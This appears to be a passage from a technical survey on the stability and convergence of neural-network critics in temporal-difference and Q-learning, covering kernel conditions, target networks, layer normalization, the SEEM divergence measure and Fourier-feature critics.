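In the lazy regime, K is constant and the same argument extends to networks. Let e be the error relative to Q^π on finitely many pairs, and let D be the diagonal matrix of stationary probabilities. With small steps, the error follows

de/dt = −K D (e − γPe).

If K is invertible, we can measure the error by eᵀK⁻¹e. Because K⁻¹ cancels K, this quantity changes at rate −2eᵀD(e − γPe), which is at most −2(1 − γ)‖e‖²_μ by the contraction argument above. The error therefore shrinks however large the off-diagonal entries of K are, because the harmful combinations of errors that the kernel condition covers cannot occur with on-policy data.

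In *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, Agazzi and Lu (2019) proved this for models that are only approximately linear. They multiply the model's output by a large factor, so that a small change in the weights is enough to fit the values. A wide network with the usual initial weights already has such a factor, equal to the square root of its width. If the model can represent any values on a finite set of states, the squared error in the K⁻¹ norm falls at least as fast as exp(−(1 − γ)t/2κ²), where t is training time and κ converts between that norm and the weighted one. κ² is at least 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K, so with an eigenvalue of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound takes at least about 14,000 units of training time to halve.

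Agazzi and Lu prove that a model with fewer weights than there are states converges to a nearby fixed point if its initial values are zero. The fixed point's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linearized approximation, plus a term that vanishes as the output factor grows.

They also tested a three-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which TD learning diverges even with on-policy data. The approximator has one parameter, and its possible value functions form a spiral. The TD update keeps pushing the estimate outwards along the curve. An output factor of 100 prevents this divergence by putting the model in the lazy regime, where it stays close to its starting point and the curve is almost straight. Learning then converges to a local fixed point rather than to the true values, which lie at the centre of the spiral.

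Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, give an explicit rate for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width m. Only the hidden weights train. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights back into a ball of radius B around their initial values if they have left it, and at the end it returns the average of all the weights. The main theorem assumes independent samples from μ, with not too many inputs close to the point where any ReLU unit switches on. After T steps, the expected squared error in the weighted norm, relative to the projected fixed point, is at most

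16(B² + s²)/((1 − γ)²√T) + O(B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4)),

where s² bounds the variance of the updates. The last two terms come from replacing the network with its linearization.

The bound is very loose at practical scales. Any two linearized critics in the ball differ by at most 2B at any input, so the bound is uninformative until the first term falls below 4B². At γ = 0.99, that takes at least 1.6 billion steps. Rewards of 1 can produce values of 100, so B must be about 100. The width terms then fall below 1 only if m exceeds roughly 10²⁰, ignoring constants. Dividing the rewards by 100 lowers the required width only to about 10¹⁶ for the same relative accuracy.

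Cai and colleagues show that the projected fixed point lies within 1/(1 − γ) times the approximation error of Q^π, again in the weighted norm. At infinite width, the limit is Q^π itself if Q^π is in the class of functions that a lazy network can reach within the ball. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) splits the error similarly for partially observed environments, bounding the squared weighted error by three times the sum of a linearization error, an optimization error and an approximation error.

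### From evaluation to Q-learning

When the backup takes a maximum, the next action depends on the current values, so no single distribution stays stationary during learning. Cai and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the exploration policy. For some ν > 0 and any two critics in the ball, the mean squared difference between the critics' values on the exploration data must be at least (γ + ν)² times the mean squared difference between their highest values in each state.

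This is a severe restriction. Suppose two critics agree on every action except one, which is the best action under both, and their values for it differ by d in every state. If the exploration policy chooses that action with probability p, the assumption requires pd² ≥ (γ + ν)²d², so p must exceed γ². With A actions, the policy chooses some action with probability at most 1/A. For a critic flexible enough to change each action's values separately, the assumption therefore fails once γ reaches 0.71 with two actions and 0.5 with four. Cai and colleagues call the assumption strong and knew of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

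*A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) extended the analysis to ReLU networks of any depth and to consecutive, correlated transitions. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its bound on the average squared error as T^(−1/2) + m^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, plus the projection error. The bound requires conditions on the data from a fixed policy. Halving the width term, m^(−1/6), requires a network 64 times as wide.

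*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) objects that the linearization term in this bound grows as √(log T), so no number of steps guarantees a chosen accuracy. The objection is fair for a network of fixed width. Widening the network as T grows can keep the term small, but then the theorem describes a different network for each training length.

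### Networks whose features move

A critic in the lazy regime keeps the features it had at initialization. Mean-field scaling divides the network's output by the number of neurons N instead of √N, so each neuron must move a distance that does not shrink with width. Theorists describe the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights and study how training changes that distribution.

Under this scaling, Agazzi and Lu prove that if on-policy TD learning converges, its limit is the true value function wherever μ has weight. The result requires that the neurons can jointly approximate any function and that their initial distribution is spread widely enough. Its claim about the limit is stronger than the one for lazy networks, whose limit may be only locally optimal, but Agazzi and Lu could not prove that training converges.

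*Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020) proves that TD learning and Q-learning with a two-layer network minimize the mean-squared projected Bellman error at a sublinear rate. This error is the gap between the critic and the projection of its backup. The network's features also converge to the best ones for the task. Even when the projected error is zero, the critic's distance from the true values depends on what the projection discards.

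*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) gives a condition under which training with noise converges. If the targets were frozen, the distribution of neurons would relax towards the minimizer for those targets. In actual training, the targets and their minimizer move with the critic. If relaxation is stronger than the minimizer's sensitivity to the targets, the network converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. The result extends to off-policy soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth version. It covers only infinitely wide networks trained in continuous time on the exact average update. The regularization that comes with the noise makes the equilibrium differ from the true value function, and the paper bounds that difference.

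Li and colleagues analyse a finite network trained with the updates that practitioners use, taking one stochastic gradient step on all weights and then making a fresh copy of the critic for the next targets. Their environments have episodes of H stages, observations on a sphere in d dimensions, and values that depend on unknown quadratic functions of the observation. After one step on an informative target, the hidden layer has learned part of the quadratic signal. The critic's response to that signal is 2(d + 1) times as large as when only the output weights train, or 36 times as large at d = 17.

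That factor depends on the initial scale of the weights. The hidden weights start with length 1 while the inputs have length √d, so the output weights contribute only a small share of the kernel. Starting the hidden weights at length √d would multiply that share by d and reduce the advantage to about 3. The network also uses the 1/√m scaling of the lazy regime, and the neural tangent kernel determines the leading part of the first step's response. The result therefore shows a benefit of training the hidden layer that does not require the kernel to change.

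For many updates, Li and colleagues specialize to two actions and a reward that arrives only at the last stage. An accurate critic for the last stage is not necessary before earlier stages start learning. If its two action values are c + βg and c − βg, where g is a feature of the state, the maximum is c + β|g|. In these environments that quantity is correlated with g, so it already carries a signal back to the previous stage. After K updates, the largest error over all states, actions and stages is at most

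exp(−λK/16H) + errors from sampling and finite width,

after subtracting a shift for each stage that does not depend on the action. At d = 17, λ is about 0.018, so the first term halves after about 600 updates per stage. The shifts may be as large as the values themselves, but they do not change the greedy policy.

This is a sup-norm guarantee for a network whose kernel is far from diagonal. It doesn't need the kernel condition because each stage has its own critic, which learns only from the next stage's critic, so updating a critic never changes its own targets. Updating a discounted critic that evaluates all states with one set of weights does change its own targets. The guarantee also relies on fresh episodes with random actions for each update. For the result about total reward, the number of episodes that Li and colleagues show to be sufficient grows as roughly d^10.5, before logarithmic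 factors.

### What a target network changes

With a target network, a critic trains on fixed targets for a while. As *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) notes, the main network's update then becomes an ordinary least-squares regression. For an infinitely wide network the solution has a closed form. Let X be the pairs in the buffer, y their targets and Q₀ the critic when the targets were last refreshed. After training for a time t,

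Q_t(x) = Q₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−tK(X, X))] (y − Q₀(X)).

As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the critic matches every target. At any other pair x, the critic's value is its initial value plus a weighted sum of the differences between the targets and the initial values at the buffer pairs. This is kernel regression, and the weights are the entries of K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹.

Whether the next refresh moves closer to a fixed point depends on these weights at the next pairs, meaning the next states with their best actions, which are used to compute the targets. If the absolute values of the weights sum to less than 1/γ at every next pair, the refresh is a sup-norm contraction on the targets, by the row-sum criterion. A next pair that is in the buffer has weight 1 on its own target and 0 on the others, whatever the kernel. Broad generalization therefore does not prevent contraction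 when the critic is fully fitted and all its next pairs are in the buffer.

The weights can be large outside the buffer. With data at positions 0 and 1, the kernel 1 + xy gives the earlier straight line, and the absolute values of its weights at position 2 sum to 3. In the earlier example with a missing pair y, the buffer contains only x, and the single weight is K(y, x)/K(x, x). Running each fit to completion therefore diverges at the same kernel values as training without a target network, and otherwise settles at the same wrong estimates.

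*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly concludes that, when linear approximators evaluate a policy, target networks change how learning proceeds but not the solution it converges to. They also do not restore convergence on off-policy data when the projected backup fails to contract. In the earlier example, the values θ and 2θ diverge at γ = 0.9 when each fit is completed, and they also grow with any smaller number of steps between refreshes.

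Delayed targets help when the completed fit would converge but a single step is unstable. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, treat TD learning and a completed fit as two ends of a range set by the number of steps between target refreshes. They conclude that target networks can counteract poor conditioning in the Jacobian of the TD update, the matrix that describes how the average update changes with the weights. They prove convergence even for nonlinear critics and off-policy data, given a well-chosen refresh frequency and some regularity conditions.

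In the earlier variant of the two-state example, where each state also has a small feature of its own, holding the targets for 300 steps made the values converge. With the same γ and α, the values diverge with five steps per refresh and converge with six, although each refresh then removes less than 1% of the error in the long run.

St-Arnaud and colleagues report that Che and colleagues proved in 2024 that over-parameterized linear models with periodic refreshes converge to an optimal solution on a fixed data set, under mild assumptions. St-Arnaud and colleagues extend the closed form above to a sequence of mini-batches, each with frozen targets. The order of the batches affects the final critic, because fitting one batch changes its values at pairs from earlier batches. Their theorem assumes deterministic transitions and does not establish that successive refreshes converge.

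They tested the formula on DoorKey, a small deterministic grid world in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door. They added rewards for intermediate goals and used the closed-form solution as the critic instead of a network. The training loss jumped whenever new data entered the buffer, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. This shows that the critic can fit its current targets, but the loss can be low even when the targets are wrong.

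In a second experiment, an optimization solver searched the closed-form critic for high-value state-action pairs to add to the buffer. On an 8 × 8 grid after 1,000 learning steps, this raised the average score of a deep Q-learning agent from 0 to 0.10, and that of a variant with a softmax backup from 0.74 (standard deviation 0.24) to 1.02 (0.22). These gains come from better exploration, so they are not evidence about contraction.

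### Stability without a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, looked for conditions under which a critic of finite width converges without a target network. Let φ be the weights and

δ(φ) = E[ (r + γQ(x′) − Q(x)) ∇Q(x) ]

the average TD update. Their stability criterion requires the Jacobian J of δ to satisfy vᵀJ(φ)v < 0 for every nonzero vector v and almost every φ. Integrating J along the line from a fixed point φ∗ to φ shows that the average update then has a negative inner product with φ − φ∗, so a small enough step reduces the distance to φ∗. The proof of convergence also assumes shrinking step sizes, weights confined to a bounded region and data whose distribution settles quickly.

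Differentiating δ splits vᵀJv into two terms:

off-policy term: γE[ (v · ∇Q(x′)) (v · ∇Q(x)) ] − E[ (v · ∇Q(x))² ]

nonlinear term: E[ (r + γQ(x′) − Q(x)) · vᵀ∇²Q(x)v ].

The two states have values θ and 2θ, so their gradients are 1 and 2 and the nonlinear term is zero. If both states lead to state 2 and have equal weight, the off-policy term is 3γ − 2.5 for v = 1. It is positive when γ exceeds 5/6, the same threshold above which the earlier fit diverged. With on-policy data, x and x′ have the same distribution, so the off-policy term is at most −(1 − γ)E[(v · ∇Q(x))²].

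The criterion is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the earlier two-state example, one state leads to the other, γ = 0.9, and the off-diagonal kernel entry is 0.5. Those updates converge even though they don't meet the criterion.

### How layer normalization bounds the two terms

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With the scaling that Gallici and colleagues use, the normalized vector has length at most 1 for any input and any hidden weights. The network then applies an activation function and a final layer of weights. If the activation changes by at most L per unit of input, the gradient with respect to the final weights has length at most L.

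For a direction v that changes only the final weights, let a = v · ∇Q(x′) and b = v · ∇Q(x). The off-policy term is the average of γab − b², which has a maximum of γ²a²/4 at b = γa/2. Since |a| is at most L|v|, the term is at most (γL/2)²|v|². This bound holds however badly the buffer matches the policy, because it contains no ratio between the two. The hidden weights add a term that shrinks as 1/k, where k is the layer's width, and the nonlinear term shrinks as 1/√k because the network becomes almost linear in its weights.

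The remaining bound is positive (0.245 at γ = 0.99 and L = 1), so normalization and width alone do not establish stability. Gallici and colleagues cancel it with an ℓ2 penalty on the final-layer weights, with a strength slightly above (γL/2)². They add a small penalty on the hidden weights and prove that the criterion holds for every width above an unspecified finite threshold. They also dispute the conclusion of Yue and colleagues that layer normalization alone is enough, since the unpenalized term can be positive in some environments.

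The penalty can move the fixed point far from the true values. For example, a pair that leads back to itself with a reward of 1 has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If its normalized feature vector has length 1, the penalized final weight settles at 1/(0.01 + 0.245), which gives a value of about 3.9. Gallici and colleagues warn that a large penalty draws the fixed points towards zero, and they recommend using it sparingly and initially only on the final layer. They also note that even an unpenalized TD fixed point may have a nonzero value error.

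The contraction is guaranteed only for the distance between weights, and the distance between values can grow while the weights get closer. For example, consider two self-looping states with features (1, 0) and (2, 1), equal sampling, γ = 0.9 and α = 1. A weight error of (1, −3) gives value errors of 1 and −1. One average update reduces the length of the weight error from 3.16 to 3.13 but raises the largest value error from 1 to 1.05. The values do eventually converge as the weights converge, but only to those of φ∗.

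Two further restrictions matter for Q-learning with large networks. First, the derivation assumes that a given policy chooses the next action, while Q-learning takes a maximum that changes with the weights. The bound on the final weights holds at any next state-action pair, so it should carry over to Q-learning wherever one action is strictly best. Second, the scaling makes the gradients of the hidden weights shrink as 1/√k. Only the final layer learns from the data in the limit, so the stability guarantee for very wide critics applies to a limit without feature learning.

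### The test on Baird's counterexample

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a small environment in which off-policy TD learning diverges even with a linear approximator. Gallici and colleagues found that layer normalization together with a small ℓ2 penalty stabilized learning there. Normalization accounted for most of the effect, and the penalty alone made relatively little difference. The experiment supports the predicted mechanism but cannot show the bias from the penalty, because the penalty pulls estimates toward zero and the true values are already zero, as all rewards in Baird's example are zero.

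Their practical algorithm, PQN, applies Q-learning to data from many parallel copies of the environment, without a target network or a large replay buffer. Layer normalization without any penalty stabilized every environment they tried except Baird's example, so most of the experiments fall outside the theorem's guarantee. On Atari games, PQN worked best with targets that combine rewards over several steps, which clearly beat the one-step targets that the theorem covers. In wall-clock time, PQN trained up to 50 times faster than Rainbow, an established deep Q-learning agent, but Rainbow needed slightly fewer game frames to reach the same score.

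## Kernel measurements in real critics

The kernel of a finite critic is simple to compute for any sample of state-action pairs, with one backward pass per pair. Ordinary ReLU critics violate the kernel condition so badly that the condition cannot distinguish critics that learn from those that diverge. When the data set is fixed, another quantity computed from K can distinguish them.

### Row ratios before training

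Achiam and colleagues computed K for randomly initialized networks with tanh, ReLU or sine activations on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. They collected 1,000 state-action pairs from each robot with a policy that drives every motor at full torque in a random direction. They varied width from 32 to 256 units in networks with two hidden layers, and depth from one to four hidden layers of 64 units. They averaged each result over three initializations and measured K only before training because divergence usually starts early.

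To measure how widely a critic generalizes, they divided the average off-diagonal entry in a row of K by the diagonal entry. This is the row ratio:

R(x) = (1/N) · Σ |K(x, y)| / K(x, x), summed over all pairs y other than x,

where N is the number of pairs. The row ratio is 0 for a table. It is close to 1 if training on x changes every other value about as much as the value at x.

| Network | Diagonal entries K(x, x) | Row ratio |
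|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | larger | no clear trend |
| More layers | smaller | larger |
| ReLU activation | usually the largest | usually the largest |
| Sine activation | large | small |

A large diagonal entry means the critic learns quickly at a given step size. Achiam and colleagues therefore expected ReLU critics to learn fast but generalize aggressively, and thought sine critics offered the best combination.

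The infinite-width theory agrees with the results for ReLU networks. The recursion of St-Arnaud and colleagues gives a kernel entry between two perpendicular inputs that is 16% of the diagonal entry with one hidden layer, 23% with two, 27% with three and 29% with four. Width does not appear in the recursion.

For equally sampled pairs, the kernel condition requires every row ratio to be below (1 − γ)/((1 + γ)N), which is about 0.000005 for 1,000 pairs and γ = 0.99. Achiam and colleagues present their row ratios as bar charts without numerical values, but the recursion gives an idea of their size. With two hidden layers and inputs of length 1, every off-diagonal entry is at least 8% of the diagonal, even for inputs that point in opposite directions. The row ratio is then at least 0.08, about 16,000 times the limit. Adding data widens the gap, because the limit shrinks as 1/N while the row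 ratio, as an average, stays roughly constant.

Even a sine critic with a row ratio ten times smaller would be far from meeting the condition, so the row ratio can be used to compare architectures but not to show that any of them is stable.

### PreQN

Achiam and colleagues designed PreQN (Preconditioned Q-Networks) to make each update behave more like an update to a table. It trains the critic on batches of 256 transitions in four steps:

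1. Compute the TD error Δ of each transition, which is its target minus its current value, using a single critic and no target network.
2. Compute K for the batch and solve KZ = Δ for Z by least squares.
3. Apply the usual gradient update with Z in place of Δ.
4. Shrink the step until the cosine between the actual change in the batch's values and Δ is at least 0.97.

Step 2 cancels the generalization within the batch. Suppose the batch contains keeping and replacing a high-mileage engine, and the kernel matrix has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.8. The value of keeping should rise by 1, and the value of replacing is already correct. An ordinary update with α = 1 raises the value of keeping by 1 but also raises the value of replacing by 0.8. PreQN solves for Z = (2.78, −2.22), which raises the value of keeping by 1 and leaves the value of replacing unchanged. Step 4 checks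 that the update is small enough for this linear calculation to hold.

PreQN cancels interference only within the batch, and it can increase interference with pairs outside the batch. If a third pair has kernel entries of 0.8 with keeping and 0.5 with replacing, the ordinary update raises its value by 0.8 and PreQN raises it by 1.11.

PreQN is equivalent to natural-gradient Q-learning if both use the same samples. A natural gradient rescales the update according to how strongly each direction in weight space affects the network's outputs. Achiam and colleagues use the equivalence to explain the stability without a target network that Knight and Lerner found in natural-gradient Q-learning in 2018.

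"Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning" compares PreQN with TD3 and SAC on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Swimmer and Ant, with seven random seeds per task. For each algorithm, it reports the better of ReLU and sine activations, which was sine for PreQN and ReLU for the other two. PreQN scored higher than the baselines on Swimmer and Ant and lower on Hopper. It used one critic, plain gradient steps and no target network, whereas TD3 and SAC used target networks and the Adam optimizer. The PreQN implementation was more than 50% slower than SAC because it needs a separate backward pass for each state-action pair in the batch and must then solve a system of equations.

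With ReLU, PreQN occasionally diverged. Lowering the learning rate prevented this but noticeably reduced performance. Achiam and colleagues concluded that cancelling generalization within the batch does not solve divergence in general and that the choice of architecture still matters. The example with a third pair suggests why. PreQN controls only the off-diagonal entries within the batch, and ReLU networks have the largest off-diagonal entries.

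### Better-aligned updates and lower returns

If K is close to diagonal, an update should move the values almost directly towards their targets. Achiam and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between the actual change in the values, Q′ − Q, and the intended change, y − Q, where y is the vector of targets. A cosine of 1 means the update changed the values in exactly the intended proportions.

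TD3 with sine activations had better-aligned updates than TD3 with ReLU, as expected from the kernel measurements, but it generally got lower returns. SAC also performed better with ReLU.

Achiam and colleagues caution that they did not retune any hyperparameters for the sine networks, and that the settings they took from earlier work were well tuned for ReLU. They suspect that TD3 with sine would do better with a target network that updates faster. The alignment results also come from only three seeds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that local kernels reduce returns, but it shows that better alignment is not enough to raise them.

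One reason is that alignment measures progress towards the current targets, which can be badly wrong early in training. In the bus engine example, one exact backup from zero has perfect alignment and leaves a largest error of 4.81. Alignment also gives no information about the values of actions the agent has not yet tried, which influence what it explores next.

### A test for divergence on fixed data

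In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. Yue and colleagues used K to determine when a critic's values diverge in this setting. Let X be the stored state-action pairs and X∗ the next states paired with their greedy actions. Let u be the vector of errors Q(X) − r − γQ(X∗). A small gradient step with learning rate η changes Q(X) by −ηK(X, X)u and Q(X∗) by −ηK(X∗, X)u. If the greedy actions stay the same, the new errors are

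u′ = u + ηAu, where A = γK(X∗, X) − K(X, X).

The errors grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. With a single stored pair x and next pair x∗, SEEM is γK(x∗, x) − K(x, x). It is positive when training on x raises the target more than it raises the estimate, so the error grows with every step. The earlier example with a missing pair diverged for this reason once K(y, x) exceeded 1.11.

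SEEM depends on which state-action pair leads to which, whereas the kernel condition has to cover every possible environment. Three of the earlier two-state examples show this difference at γ = 0.9.

| Example | Kernel condition | SEEM | Training with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values θ and 2θ, both states lead to state 2 | violated | +0.40 | diverges |
| Off-diagonal entry 0.5, each state leads to itself | violated | −0.05 | converges |
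| Off-diagonal entry 0.5, both states lead to state 1 | violated | −0.15 | converges |

In the first example, SEEM equals 6γ − 5 when γ is above 5/6, so it turns positive at the same threshold as before. Yue and colleagues point out that if each next pair is almost the same as the pair before it, as when the data are nearly on-policy, A is approximately −(1 − γ)K(X, X). That matrix has no positive eigenvalues, however broadly the critic generalizes.

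They tested SEEM on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated control tasks. They trained TD3 without a policy constraint and replaced its slowly moving target network with a direct copy of the current critic. Across runs with different discount factors, the values eventually exceeded one million in exactly the runs where SEEM was positive. Within a run, the values stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply, and then the two grew together.

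In one maze run, the values rose while SEEM stayed low, and SEEM showed the rise only when computed from the normalized kernel. On D4RL, SEEM detected divergence as it began but did not predict how many steps remained before the run failed.

### Why the kernel settles

The test is only reliable if A stops changing. Yue and colleagues assume that after some training step, the ratios between the kernel's entries stay fixed and the greedy actions stop changing. They observed both behaviors in every D4RL locomotion and maze task they examined, using three-layer networks of ordinary width. They do not know why training reaches this state.

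The weights of a diverging critic grow without limit in a nearly constant direction, so the critic is not in the lazy regime. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network by λ multiplies its output by about λ^L and its kernel by about λ^(2L−2). Yue and colleagues checked this on a three-layer critic from a diverging run. Multiplying the weights by 10 multiplied the output by 999.78 and the kernel by 9,999.84, and the kernel's direction hardly changed.

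The greedy actions settle because they move to the edge of the allowed range, where an unnormalized critic tends to assign the largest values. Each update also raises the values of these actions most, so they remain the greedy choice.

### Predicting the step at which training crashes

Since the kernel grows with the weights, larger errors grow faster. For plain gradient descent, Yue and colleagues show that the size g of the errors follows

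dg/dt = Cλg^(3−2/L),

where λ is now SEEM, C is a constant and t is training time. With L = 1 the critic is linear and the errors grow exponentially. With L = 2 the right-hand side is proportional to g², so 1/g falls along a straight line and reaches zero after a finite number of steps. At that point the values become infinite.

They tested the prediction on a toy problem because divergence with plain gradient descent on D4RL was too fast to record. An agent moves around a plane in eight directions and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The data set has 100 state-action pairs, and the critic is a two-layer network with 200 hidden units. They fitted the line 0.87 − 0.00144t to 1/g between steps 450 and 500, which reaches zero at step 605. Training collapsed there, and the weights and values stopped being valid numbers. The fitted g was only about 7 at step 500, so the prediction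 came before the values became extreme. In a similar experiment with three layers, g^(−4/3) fell along a straight line, as expected from the formula.

Adam changes how fast the values grow but not the condition for divergence. Once the gradient keeps a constant direction, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η at each step. The length of the weight vector therefore grows by about η√P per step, where P is the number of weights, and the values grow as t^L, where L is the number of layers. For a HalfCheetah critic with 72,193 weights and a learning rate of 0.0003, the length grows by about 0.08 per step. In the D4RL runs with three-layer critics, the weights grew linearly and the values cubically, so the values grew about eightfold each time the number of steps since the onset of divergence doubled.

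### Layer normalization

ReLU networks become linear functions far from their training data. Yue and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer ReLU network, the kernel between x and λx grows in proportion to λ. In their example, a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units, raising the output at (0.1, 0.2) raised the output at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. If a stored transition led from the first point to the second, then at γ = 0.99 its target would rise about 4.5 times as fast as its estimate.

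Layer normalization before each activation removes this growth. Yue and colleagues prove that, with normalization, the kernel between x and any other input stays below some constant. In their illustration, the kernel was largest at the trained point and fell with distance. But the constant may exceed K(x, x)/γ, so SEEM could still be positive. They call their explanation of how normalization lowers SEEM intuitive, not rigorous. Gallici and colleagues added a weight penalty to close this gap.

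They also compared several remedies on recorded data from Walker2d.

| Remedy | SEEM and values during training |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | low SEEM, stable values |
| Weight normalization | clearly lower SEEM, milder divergence |
| Batch normalization | low SEEM at first, rising later, with large swings in the values |
| Dropout or weight decay | similar to no remedy |
| Imitating the actions in the data | lower SEEM, at the cost of a strong bias towards those actions |

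Imitation is the usual way to control divergence in offline learning. Yue and colleagues tested it on a large maze where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal. With a weak imitation term, the values eventually diverged and performance dropped to zero. With a strong one, the robot copied the poor data and never solved the maze. Layer normalization kept the values stable when the imitation term was weak.

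Across six maze data sets, layer normalization raised the average score of the offline algorithm Diffusion Q-learning from 29.6 to 73.1 out of 100. Yue and colleagues' main result, 80.8, also used a sampling scheme that favours successful trajectories when training the policy. Layer normalization alone did not beat the best competing method, which scored 77.2.

The improvement also depended on which layers were normalized. In one large maze, the score was 72.7 with normalization in all three hidden layers, 8.3 without it in the first layer, and 0 without it in the last. In another maze of the same size, all three arrangements scored between 66 and 78. The kernel argument does not predict such a difference.

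Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues trained on random subsets of the locomotion data and summed scores across nine tasks. With 1% of the transitions, normalization raised the total from about 50 to 300 for CQL, which penalizes the values of actions outside the data, and from 70 to 228 for TD3 with an imitation term. With all the data, normalization made little difference. This fits the theory, since a smaller subset leaves more next state-action pairs far from any pair in the data, and their values depend only on generalization.

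On the 10% and 50% subsets, a moving-average target network and a second critic each reduced divergence, and layer normalization improved the results further. But SEEM as defined does not account for a slowly moving target network or a policy constraint, so it cannot predict whether an algorithm that relies on them will diverge.

### Kernels when the data keep changing

Yue and colleagues state that their analysis does not extend to online training, because the agent keeps adding transitions to its buffer and the new data disturb the kernel's direction. But layer normalization still worked in their two online experiments, on Hopper and Walker. SAC without a target network scored close to zero, and adding layer normalization raised its score to match ordinary SAC.

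Later online studies have mostly used the rank of K, the number of independent directions among the critic's gradients. If the rank is low, the critic cannot adjust the values of many state-action pairs separately. Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, tracked this rank in critics whose activation functions are ratios of polynomials with trainable coefficients. In most runs they trained SAC with ten updates per environment step and computed K at several points during training.

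On MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, larger initial coefficients gave K a higher rank, and only agents with large coefficients solved the tasks. Small coefficients led to instability and inflated values. On the DeepMind Control Suite, K had a fairly high rank at every setting, and returns showed no clear trend. Low rank was therefore a sign of possible trouble, but rank did not help pick the better agent when it was high in all of them. The coefficients also affect the size of the activations and gradients, so the MetaWorld result does not establish that higher rank caused the better performance.

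A high rank does not imply a local kernel either. If K is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else, it has full rank, but its row ratio is about 100,000 times the limit in the kernel condition.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) studied the off-diagonal entries more directly. Churn is the change that training on one batch causes in a network's outputs for data outside that batch, and PreQN does not correct this interference. As agents trained on a sequence of tasks lost the ability to learn new ones, the rank of K fell and churn grew.

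Tang and colleagues' method, C-CHAIN, adds a training term that penalizes changes in the outputs for data outside the batch. It improved learning across 24 environments and beat related methods in most of them. Unlike the comparison of sine and ReLU in TD3, this experiment links weaker interference to better returns. But Tang and colleagues show that C-CHAIN also adjusts the effective step size, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the kernel alone. The experiment also used a sequence of changing tasks, which is a harsher setting than a single benchmark task.

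Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, give a theoretical reason why the rank may fall, though they do not show that it must. A randomly initialized overparameterized network has a full-rank kernel with probability one, but this guarantee does not cover later rounds of online learning, which start from the previous round's weights. Their experiments addressed a separate problem, the shrinking influence of new data as the buffer grows, and measured the networks' ability to learn by gradient size instead of by K. In related work, *XQC* (2025) compared critics by the curvature of their loss and found that better-conditioned critics tended to earn higher returns after a million steps.

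Yue and colleagues used K to predict when a critic would fail in the toy problem, but none of these online studies did. The forecast worked because the data were fixed and the greedy actions had settled, so A kept the same direction long enough to extrapolate. An online agent can correct an inflated value by trying the action, which changes X and often X∗ as well. Its return also depends on whether the critic ranks the actions correctly and on which states the agent explores, and SEEM measures neither.

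## Experiments on kernel locality and sample efficiency

The kernel condition suggests that a critic with a more local kernel should learn better, because training on one state-action pair would change the value estimates of fewer others. Researchers have tested this idea with Fourier features of different frequencies and with activation functions that respond to only a narrow range of inputs. But in continuous control, Fourier critics did best when they started from very low frequencies, which make the kernel broad. Local kernels helped on small problems whose data covered every state, and in some agents that play Atari games.

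### Fourier critics on simulated robots

Li and Pathak replaced the first layer of SAC's networks with trainable Fourier features. They compared these networks with plain ReLU networks of about the same size on eight DeepMind Control tasks, using settings that earlier work had tuned for plain networks. Over five seeds per task, the Fourier networks did clearly better on six tasks and slightly better on the other two. The gains were larger on four tasks in which the agent sees only camera images.

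Small initial values of σ worked best. Li and Pathak used 0.001 for the cheetah, walker and hopper robots and 0.01 for the other state-based tasks, and larger values lowered the returns. The contraction proof, however, requires a large σ. In the earlier example with 1,000 other pairs at least 8.1° apart, the threshold in the same units was 5.6, which is 560 to 5,600 times the values Li and Pathak used.

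Most of the gain from Fourier features came from using them in the critic. An agent with Fourier features only in the critic learned as well as one with them in both networks, while an agent with them only in the policy did about as badly as the plain baseline. Keeping the random frequencies fixed instead of training them slowed learning on all four tasks in that comparison, and the slowdown grew with the number of inputs. An infinitely wide network would not get this benefit from training, because its frequencies barely change.

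Li and Pathak attribute the improvement to noise in the bootstrapped targets. They expect this noise to vary more sharply across states and actions than the true values do, so a critic that is slow to learn high frequencies should average much of it out. To test this, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 30 to every target. Rewards were at most 1 per step and γ was 0.99, so no return could exceed 100, and the largest standard deviation was almost a third of that limit. The Fourier critics kept more of their performance than the plain ones as the noise grew.

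They then removed the target network. Plain networks failed to learn any of the tasks. Fourier networks still learned well, except on the humanoid. They learned to walk with a four-legged robot faster than they had with a target network, because new information no longer had to pass through a delayed copy.

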